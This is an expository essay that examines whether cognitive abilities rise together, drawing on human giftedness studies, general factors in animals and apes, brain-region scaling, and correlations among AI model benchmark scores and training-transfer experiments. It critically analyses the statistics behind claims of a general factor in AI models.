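*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski and colleagues, 2001) reports on the most extreme group, 320 adolescents who had reached that level in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. Ten years later, they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. Their abilities had not merged into one general talent, because those who had been stronger in mathematical reasoning still differed sharply from those stronger in verbal reasoning in what they studied and the work they chose.

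This doesn't prove that abilities are less closely linked at the top, because selecting people for an extreme score on one test produces a group tilted toward that ability even without a law of diminishing returns. Suppose verbal and mathematical ability correlate at 0.5 at every level. People in the top 1 in 10,000 on verbal ability would average about 4 SD above the mean on it but only 2 SD above the mean in mathematics, and about one in 40 of them would also be in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics. The same arithmetic helps explain an older sample of 144 precocious 13-year-olds, described in *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children*, of whom 106 qualified only in mathematics, 20 only in verbal reasoning and 18 in both.

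The lack of correlation between *g* and tilt (the gap between two ability scores) doesn't help either, because the sum and difference of two scores with the same spread are always uncorrelated. A more informative test is whether the typical size of the gap, in either direction, grows with ability. If two standardized scores correlate at 0.5 and Spearman's law of diminishing returns does not hold, the gap has an SD of 1 at every level. A bottleneck would make the gap tiny among the least able and wide among the most able.

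Gifted people show that someone can be much stronger in one ability and still be strong in the others. In the example, the weaker ability is still higher than that of about 98 percent of people. Savants, who have a narrow skill but low general ability, are a rare exception. But the human range ends at about 6 SD above average, and most of the evidence for the law of diminishing returns comes from people within 2 SD of average.

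### General factors in other animals

Studies of other species extend the comparison below the human range. Researchers give animals of one species several tasks, such as finding hidden food, learning which signal brings a reward and remembering a location, and check whether the same individuals do well on all of them. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in primates, mice, dogs and some birds. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since reported evidence of one in pigeons, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

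In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart and her colleagues judged this evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said researchers still had to check what the factor measures, especially in primates. They think animals develop some skills automatically and learn others, practising them until they become automatic. General learning ability would then produce many separate skills that look specialised in an adult.

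A later analysis was less encouraging. *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-human Animals?* (2020), by Maxime Poirier and colleagues, collected 555 correlations between tasks and found an average of 0.185. This is compatible with the lower end of the range summarised in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, which cites reports that one factor explains between 30 and 60 percent of the variance in animal batteries. In a battery of five tasks that all correlate at 0.185, the first principal component accounts for 35 percent of the variance. The percentage makes weak correlations look strong, because the component would account for 20 percent even if the tasks were completely unrelated, and for more in a small sample.

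Noise could make abilities look less strongly linked than they are. If half of the variation in each animal task's scores came from chance, such as a mouse's mood that morning, abilities that correlate at 0.37 would produce scores that correlate at 0.185. On the other hand, some tasks may correlate only because they all reward quick learning of associations. The general factor would then be the simplest kind of sampling effect.

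Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland, in *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011), compared 62 primate species rather than individuals. They counted published reports of animals inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another, and allowed for how much researchers had studied each species. The five measures were positively correlated, and one factor explained about two thirds of the variance. High scores seem to have evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

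A general factor across species is closer to the evidence we need about scaling than a general factor across people, because species' minds differ much more. But it has the same weakness, since differences in brain size could hide tradeoffs within each species, as the budget did in the earlier example.

### Brain regions that enlarge together, and separately

The sizes of brain regions are also closely linked across species. In *Linked Regularities in the Development and Evolution of Mammalian Brains* (1995), Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (small insect-eaters such as shrews). A single factor accounted for about 96 percent of the variance in the logarithms of the regions' sizes. The main exception was the set of regions that process smell. The order in which the regions' neurons form is much the same in all the species, and regions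 that form later are disproportionately large in larger brains. Finlay and Darlington inferred that selection for any one ability would most likely enlarge almost the whole brain.

Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued in *Mosaic Evolution of Brain Structure in Mammals* (2000) that brain regions can evolve partly independently. They found that the neocortex, the outer layer heavily involved in human reasoning, was about five times as large in primates as in insectivores after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that closely connected regions had changed size together, while other regions had not.

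Both findings can be true because region sizes vary so widely across species that the 4 percent of variance not explained by brain size still allows large differences. Suppose the size of a region has an SD of a factor of ten across species. If brain size accounts for 96 percent of the variance on the logarithmic scale, the remaining scatter has an SD of a factor of 1.6. For two species with the same brain size, one 1 SD above the trend and the other 1 SD below it, the region would differ in size by a factor of 2.5. At 2 SD each way, it would differ by a factor of 6.3.

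This suggests that as a mind is scaled up, its abilities would grow together but at different rates, leaving room for specialisation. Larger brains tend to have larger regions throughout, but some regions grow more than others. However, size is only an indirect guide to ability, and both studies covered species that had survived in the wild, where an animal with one huge region and weak remaining ones would soon have died out. An AI model might not face that pressure, so it could depart much further from the trend.

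### Children and apes

In the most direct comparison of abilities across species, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. In the physical tasks, participants had to track hidden objects, compare quantities and work out which tool would reach a reward. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow a pointing finger or understand what someone was trying to do.

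| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | about 36% | about 33% |

If one general ability separated humans from apes, the children should have led by a similar margin in the physical and social tasks, but they led only in the social ones. Someone who favours a common cause could reply that the physical tasks have a low loading on it, but would then have to explain why the loading is nearly zero for the tasks that look most like an IQ test. The testers were also human, so their gestures may have been harder for the apes to read, which would have exaggerated the social gap.

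The same team later studied how individuals differed within each species on 15 of the tasks. Chimpanzees and children both had a distinct spatial factor. The chimpanzees' other scores fell under a single factor, while the children's split into one for physical skills and one for social skills. The larger-brained species therefore had more differentiated abilities, as Spearman's law would suggest if it held between species, but two species are too few to show a trend.

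Herrmann's team thinks the early social lead matters because it lets children learn other skills from people around them. A child who can copy a technique and ask for help picks up counting, tools and writing that no chimpanzee could invent alone, and human adults end up far ahead on physical problems too. In mutualist terms, social ability is strongly coupled to the other abilities, but much of the help comes from outside the child. The physical test results at two and a half could not, on their own, have predicted how far those abilities would later diverge from a chimpanzee's.

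## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

AI models are the only population whose abilities are now passing the human level. Their scores on different tests rise together, and in most comparisons they correlate more strongly than people's scores do. Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, and the rest is closer in strength to the human correlation. But the same models are ahead of human experts in some abilities and behind them in others.

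### One large factor in every battery

Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with the same scoring rule for every model. To look for a positive manifold, they treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 large language models. Scores on pairs of benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests given to people. They concluded that the scores measured achievement rather than intelligence, because the pattern resembled acquired knowledge more than reasoning about new problems.

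Later studies found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models and found that every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026 and found that benchmarks imitating paid professional work correlated with academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had scores on all five of its main benchmarks.

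Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly 15 benchmarks ranked AI models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI also combines benchmark scores, from 41 benchmarks at the latest count, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in the same data.

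| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

These percentages depend on the battery as well as on the models. If all pairs among *K* benchmarks correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

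[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]/*K*

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, that gives a share of 81 percent, close to Zhu's figure. With a correlation of 0.5, as between human tests, it gives 54 percent. When there are many benchmarks, the share is nearly equal to *r*, so Epoch AI's 50 percent implies an average correlation slightly below 0.5. Epoch AI's set of benchmarks is also the most varied, with tests of video understanding and computer use. On the broadest set of tasks, then, AI abilities seem to be linked about as closely as human ones. However, Epoch AI's figure is approximate, because it estimated many missing scores from models with similar results.

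### How many factors?

A dominant first factor doesn't rule out smaller ones, and researchers disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The disagreement comes partly from how researchers count factors. The Kaiser rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single test, and close to half of the factors in random data pass it. Parallel analysis keeps only factors that are larger than those in random data of the same size. Haznitrama's team, Zhu and Krakauer each used parallel analysis and kept one factor.

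Epoch AI found a second component of borderline significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, but worse at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. A developer's priorities seem to affect the scores, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the main component comes from one underlying ability or from separate work on each skill.

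In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A single general factor fitted worse than a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Human test batteries give the same result.

Zhu measured how much the smaller factors matter by predicting each benchmark from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the four work-related benchmarks better than one general index did, but they reduced the squared error by only 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. The general index did better with another family of prediction methods. If that leaderboard has more than one dimension, the extra ones add little predictive accuracy.

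The highest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which reports that one component explains 95 percent of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. But the calculation, as described, standardises each model's scores across the tasks, so it measures how far the same tasks are hard for different models. People can also find the same tasks hard without being equally good at everything.

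### What release dates add

Newer AI models are better at almost everything, so abilities can correlate across models from different years because of their release dates. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the correlation nearly disappears among children of the same age.

Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, so that among models released on the same day, being good at one doesn't go with being good at the other. Each skill rises every year by 1 SD of the spread among same-day models, and a study covers models released evenly over *T* years. The release dates then add *T*²/12 to the variance of each score and the same amount to their covariance. If *r*<sub>0</sub> is the correlation among same-day models, the study will find a correlation of

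(*r*<sub>0</sub> + *T*²/12)/(1 + *T*²/12)

| Years covered | No correlation among same-day models | Correlation of 0.5 among same-day models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Over five years, two unrelated skills correlate at 0.68, which is also Epoch AI's median correlation between different kinds of benchmark. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates can produce such correlations. Its data on one measure of the length of task models can complete run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ from those on the other benchmarks.

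Researchers have tried to remove the effect of release date by predicting each model's scores from it and then correlating what is left over. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. All ten pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half of the differences between models on the first factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 percent.

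Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 reasoning tasks. Adjusting for each model's parameter count (how many numbers it learns in training) lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

So a positive manifold remains after these adjustments, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7, similar to the human figure or somewhat above it. However, many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few original models. Hardy and colleagues point out that this exaggerates the precision of the results and biases them towards the most copied families.

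Adjusting for date helps show what links abilities among models of the same age. It is less useful for testing whether abilities rise together as a system improves, because it removes the improvement itself. AI scores on very different benchmarks did rise together over the years these studies cover. This is a stronger kind of joint growth than differences between people can show, but the developers of each new model were also trying to raise those scores.

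### Scores near the ceiling

Krakauer calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score above about 90 percent and the benchmark no longer separates them. Saturation can weaken the correlations between benchmarks and create a second factor where only one ability exists.

Suppose five models differ only in one ability, which increases from model A to model E. They take an easy benchmark and a hard one, and on each the chance of a correct answer rises with ability along an S-shaped curve.

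| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 2% |
| C | 88% | 12% |
| D | 98% | 50% |
| E | 100% | 88% |

Scores on the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.74, although the same ability determines both. From A to C, scores rise mostly on the easy benchmark, and from C to E they rise mostly on the hard one. With two easy and two hard benchmarks of this kind, the first component explains 87 percent of the variance and the second explains 13 percent. The second component separates easy tests from hard tests, but a researcher could mistake it for a difference between two kinds of ability.

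Ranking the models avoids this problem because both benchmarks put them in the same order, which is one reason Epoch AI uses rank correlations. But ranks become unreliable when the differences between scores are smaller than the noise. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), a study from a small laboratory, compares models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five best coding scores were within 1.3 points of each other, while the same models' science scores ranged over 9.1 points. Chance alone typically moves a score of 80 percent on 500 problems by about 1.8 points, and sometimes by twice that, so the order of those five coding scores means little.

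Kearns's results also depend heavily on the scale. With ordinary percentage scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. When he stretched the scale near 0 and 100 percent to undo the S-shape, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent. He attributes the dominant factor mainly to model size, but the stretching split it even in the version that left size out. The factors in his model can correlate, so the split doesn't mean the abilities became unrelated.

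### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. What he calls G is the first component of benchmark scores, not the cause called G in the running example. His five main benchmarks cover broad knowledge, primary-school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent between April and September 2024. He attributes the change to developers first taking the same approach, training ever larger models on more data, and later specialising.

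Each of these figures comes from seven models. In a sample that small, two benchmarks with a true correlation of 0.8 will usually show a correlation between 0.12 and 0.97. Averaging over ten pairs of benchmarks reduces this variation only partly, because all ten use the same seven models. Chance could therefore easily produce a fall from 92 to 77 percent.

Saturation may also have contributed. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59 percent in the earlier period to 80 percent in the later. As more scores approach the maximum, correlations tend to fall even if abilities are linked as closely as before, as happens when a test has too few hard questions for the most able people.

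He supports his claim of a decline with the analysis that removed release dates, which also gave 77 percent for all 19 models. He thinks this agreement is no coincidence and takes 77 percent as the current state of the field. But the 19 models include the seven from the earlier period. If the abilities of those seven really were much more closely linked, including them should have raised the figure above 77 percent. The agreement could just as easily be due to chance.

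There are even fewer data for the period after September 2024. On a battery of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 80 percent and then to 64 percent, but the last figure comes from only four models. With so few models, even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of a little over 60 percent on average. A second component looked large in that period, but Krakauer says there are too few models to test it. In all seven of his analyses that had enough models, the first component was statistically significant and the second was not.

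He also describes a "great rotation", in which the meaning of general ability changed when DeepSeek V3 entered the data. The first component's direction changed by 6.4 degrees, an angle so small that the indices before and after put nearly the same weight on every benchmark. Removing DeepSeek V3 alone from the full set of 19 models moves the direction by 5.6 degrees, so the rotation mostly reflects the influence of one unusual model in a small sample.

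### Tradeoffs beneath the general factor

After subtracting the general factor (the first component) from every score, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, once the general factor is removed, "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another".

Subtracting the first component produces almost exactly this average whether or not a tradeoff exists. His first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so subtracting it amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its five standardised scores. The five remainders measure how far each score lies above or below that average. They must add up to zero for every model, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others.

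If each of the five remainders has variance *v* and each pair has covariance *c*, the variance of their sum is 5*v* + 20*c*, because each of the ten pairs counts twice. The remainders always sum to zero, so this variance is zero and *c* = −*v*/4. The average correlation must therefore be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

The running example gives the same kind of result. In its common-cause version, no ability competes with another, yet subtracting the first component leaves a correlation of −0.33 between every pair. We therefore can't use negative leftover correlations to tell minds with a tradeoff from minds without one.

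The pattern of the remainders might still reflect a tradeoff, but differences in difficulty can produce a similar pattern. Krakauer's benchmarks fell into two groups, competition mathematics with graduate science and arithmetic with programming, and the correlation between arithmetic and science was as low as −0.80. The five imaginary models give a result close to this, although every model that is better on one benchmark is at least as good on the others. With two easy and two hard benchmarks, subtracting the first component from their scores leaves correlations of +1 within each pair and −1 between pairs. Krakauer's groups also differed in difficulty, since arithmetic and programming became easy for models before science and competition mathematics did.

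Krakauer argues that the pattern must be real because four of six pairs of benchmarks kept the same sign in both periods. Those four pairs were all negative, but with four benchmarks the remainders have to correlate at about −0.33 on average, so most pairs will be negative in any period. If three quarters of the pairs came out negative at random each time, about four of the six would still have the same sign in both periods.

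Hardy and colleagues report that as models grow, progress on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another. In a statistical model with both general and benchmark-specific factors, the general factor accounts for most of the rise in scores. A negative effect on a specific factor means that the benchmark gains less than the others, not necessarily that its score falls. If a larger model gains 2 points through the general factor and loses 0.5 through the factor for one benchmark, its score on that benchmark rises by 1.5. This divergence is a tradeoff only if the larger model would have gained more on that benchmark without its gains on others.

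Successive releases from one developer come closer to showing what happens when a single mind is scaled. Amin compared coding and science scores for 34 models from ten developers and found a correlation of 0.72. Among developers with at least four models, the correlation within each developer's own series was above 0.87. Coding and science rose together for both Google and DeepSeek, but each extra point in coding went with 1.15 points in science for Google's models and only 0.23 for DeepSeek's. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, and each developer's rate rests on only 4 to 10 releases. A rate would also look low if science scores were near their ceiling.

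In Amin's most direct case, the model stayed the same. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had more computing power to work out its answers, its balance between the two benchmarks shifted by 7.8 points towards science. More computing power, like more training, can therefore help some abilities more than others.

AI abilities may still compete with one another. A developer has limited computing power and staff, and a DeepSeek model might have gained more in science if its makers had devoted less of both to coding. Leaderboards can't show such tradeoffs because they include only the models that developers chose to build.

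### Where the abilities stand against people

Correlations between test scores across models do not depend on the models' average score on each test. If every model's score on visual puzzles dropped by 30 points, the correlations would stay the same. Models could therefore improve at everything together and still be far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this profile "jagged" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, because frontier models can match experts on hard tasks and fail tasks that most people find simple.

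Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out the rule behind patterns of coloured squares, almost perfectly, but they do little better than guessing on graduate science questions. Many models do the reverse. A single index can't describe such profiles, so a September 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one. Its test-takers include nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts, as well as AI models.

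| Ability | What defines it | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Questions in chemistry, biology and physics, and research mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic tasks | Long pieces of software and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
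| Older question answering | Reading and general-knowledge tests | Unknown, since nobody has run them on the newest models |

The best AI models lead human experts in science by a wide margin. The top model scored 94.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 81.2 percent for experts, and 80.9 percent on a set of chemistry questions, against 43.3 percent. But every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups in science, including models that nobody would have trusted with research. Scores on these benchmarks depend more on remembering facts from an entire field, which no single expert can do, than on being able to do science.

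The abilities also seem likely to cross the human range at different times. If recent trends continue, the best models will match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and the strongest humans by mid-2028. On the same trends, they will pass committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. The 95 percent ranges around these dates are several years wide, and new models have come out since the researchers fitted the index.

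The estimates rest on very little data. Only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have been scored, and the average test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of four abilities. To get consistent results, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every ability, and that each new release in a model family is likely to be better than the last.

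Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution that fitted the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles but were about to overtake every human group on agentic tasks. Better measurements of people would help most here, because the human groups' positions on agentic tasks depend on a handful of scores.

The index is useful for comparing models with people, but it isn't independent evidence that AI abilities rise together. It assumes that the human groups rank in the same order on every ability, which builds a positive manifold into the human data, and that each AI release will improve, which builds joint growth into the AI data. The method also allows an ability to raise a benchmark score but never to lower it.

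Other tests also show the gap on visual puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on patients and volunteers. One was a set of matrix puzzles like those in Kievit's studies, presented either as pictures or as text with symbols in place of the shapes. People solved about 81 percent of the puzzles as pictures but only about 44 percent as text. The best models matched or beat people on the text version but did worse on pictures.

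A second test required models to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. On a hard version with pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Models therefore seem to have had trouble reading the pictures, in addition to any weakness in reasoning.

The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, but their scores on the picture puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09. Solving picture puzzles therefore seems to be an ability outside the general factor, though it may still rise with the others. With only ten models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and +0.7.

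## What makes AI abilities rise together?

AI developers can test the three explanations by changing a model's size or training and measuring which abilities change as a result. Nobody can enlarge a child's brain or rewrite her schooling to run a similar test. Changing the model directly also avoids many of the problems with leaderboards.

| Explanation | What a developer can change | What should follow |
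|---|---|---|
| One cause | Computing power, through the model's size, training time or thinking time | Every ability rises |
| Overlapping elements | The training data, and so the pieces of knowledge and skill the model acquires | Abilities rise if they use the new pieces |
| Mutual help | Training on one skill only | Other skills rise too |

Sampling and mutualism are hard to tell apart. Training a model on mathematics might improve its coding because both skills use the same processes (sampling), or because getting better at mathematics helps it learn to code faster (mutualism). A single before-and-after comparison would show the same improvement in both cases.

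### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve models by raising that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that do everything.

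AI systems have ranged from narrow to broad. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world comes from the Claude models, which sit at one end of its second component. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and without a similar effort in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence. It is weaker still if the Claude models improved at mathematics with each release, only more slowly than at coding, because a common cause with unequal loadings would produce the same pattern.

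Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, but they might do so even if training carried over well. A better test would use a benchmark for something no developer had trained for, but outsiders can't be sure of finding one because they don't know what the models were trained on.

Epoch AI writes that in a contingent world, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". AI abilities would then keep rising together only as long as developers kept paying to improve all of them.

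Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that a system can perform well across many tasks without any underlying intelligence, by learning many tasks at once. In their proof, learning from *n* tasks instead of one shrinks the uncertainty about new tasks by a factor of about √*n*. The proof assumes that the new tasks come from the same pool as the old ones, so it doesn't apply to a task of a new kind.

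### Making a model bigger

Some developers release the same model in several sizes, which comes closest to raising G while changing nothing else. *ADAGE* (2026) tested four such families on culturally specific analogies. On the Arabic analogies, Gemma 3 rose from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1 percent at 27 billion, gaining about the same amount each time its size grew by the same factor. Qwen 3 gained 20.8 points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but only 1.9 more by 32 billion.

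On the Amharic analogies, most models stayed near chance whatever their size. The researchers suspect that the models know too little Amharic for better reasoning to help. This fits the bottleneck model, in which raising G does not improve an ability that has reached its own capacity. In a fourth family, Aya, a change in training data helped about as much as quadrupling the size of a Gemma model.

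Size also affects some abilities more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), scores for factual knowledge rose twice as fast with model size as scores for linguistic competence. The logarithm of model size accounted for 81 percent of the variance in factual knowledge but only about 50 percent in linguistic competence. If we treat log size as the common cause, the loadings are the square roots of these figures, 0.90 and 0.71.

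Larger models occasionally do worse than smaller ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models could tell impossible events from merely unlikely ones. The three smallest BLOOM models beat the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT beat the 13-billion-parameter version. This is one narrow task, but a simple common cause shouldn't produce any reversals.

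### Skills as separate pieces

Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation of scaling in 2023 that resembles Thomson's sampling theory. In their quantization model, a network's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks, and it learns the most useful ones first. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that how often each piece is used falls as a power of its rank, which leaves a long tail of rarely used pieces. The network may learn each piece suddenly, but its total error falls smoothly because there are so many pieces.

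Suppose that text requires the *k*th piece 1/*k*² times as often as the first. A network that has learned the first *n* pieces then has remaining errors roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Doubling the network's size doubles the number of pieces it can hold and halves its errors. Longer training helps less. The time needed to learn a piece is inversely proportional to how often it appears, so learning twice as many pieces takes four times as much training.

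*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compared this model's predictions with published scaling results. The model accurately predicted the benefit of size but usually underestimated the benefit of longer training. A rival "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next, implies that size and longer training help equally. The researchers don't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling either.

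The pieces in the quantization model are separate, but abilities still rise together as if they had a common cause, because every network learns the pieces in the same order. Suppose mathematics used only the odd-numbered pieces and vocabulary only the even-numbered ones. In Thomson's model, two tests with no shared elements have a correlation of zero. In the quantization model, increasing *n* raises both scores, so networks of different sizes rank in the same order on both tests. A strong correlation among networks of different sizes therefore doesn't show that the abilities have anything in common beyond network size.

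Changing the mix of training data changes the order. Suppose that code and everything else each have their own pieces, with frequencies that follow the same 1/*k*² pattern, and that a network fills its capacity with the pieces that appear most often.

| Network | Pieces for code | Pieces for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Room for 100, equal data | 50 | 50 |
| Room for 100, four times as much code | 67 | 33 |
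| Room for 200, four times as much code | 133 | 67 |

At a fixed size, adding code makes the network lose other abilities. Doubling the size makes up for the loss, but it also doubles the gap between the two columns.

A larger model can't learn pieces that are missing from its data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* points out that training repeatedly on the same text creates no new rare skills, so model size and the amount of distinct data together limit how many pieces a network learns. This may be why larger models did no better on the Amharic analogies.

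A weakness of the model is that it treats the pieces as independent. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), researchers can identify the pieces only after training, and these often don't match any skill a person would recognise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys evidence that skills depend on one another. Language models master simple tasks before the tasks that combine them, and broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. This is the best sign that AI skills help one another develop. But simple skills seem to help complex ones without being helped in return, and the mutualism equation produces runaway growth only when the help goes both ways.

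### Training on one subject and testing the rest

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a right answer. Researchers can train a model this way on mathematics alone and test its other abilities before and after.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that had received such training with the models they were made from. On average, the trained models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others. One coding model gained 30.12 points in coding and lost 23.31 points in other subjects.

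Because these models differed in many other ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on questions that needed broad knowledge helped with mathematics and code, but training on one knowledge subject did not reliably help with another.

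*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) also found that mathematics and code help each other, and attributes this to general habits. The trained models attended more to edge cases and kept better track of their earlier steps. Another team had concluded that mathematics training helps with coding because many coding problems contain algebra or counting. Both are sampling explanations, the first based on shared processes and the second on shared knowledge.

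Training a language model in one subject improves its abilities in some other subjects but not all. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. Mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from other subjects. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and reading tables improved only with direct training. The researchers suggest that models have already learned a lot about the first three from ordinary text, so any reasoning practice draws it out, but that they have to learn the others as new skills.

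The same training can push two models in opposite directions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
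| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Using outside tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Planning rose by 11.8 points in one model and fell by 4.3 in the other, which a fixed coupling between mathematics and planning can't explain.

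Another Qwen model received the same training with 5,000 coding problems mixed in. It did better at coding and also at mathematics, scoring 46.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 33.1 percent for the model that had practised only mathematics. This is the clearest case of positive coupling in these studies, but the researchers ran each version once, so some of the difference may be luck.

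Other results are mixed. *ROSS* (2026) retrained Qwen models on a selection of their own attempts. The version trained on mathematics improved on every coding and instruction-following test. The version trained on coding lost 1.77 points on one mathematics competition and gained 1.61 and 2.70 on two others. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics barely improved performance in code or science, and it made larger models worse at zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house.

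### Lost knowledge or lost habits?

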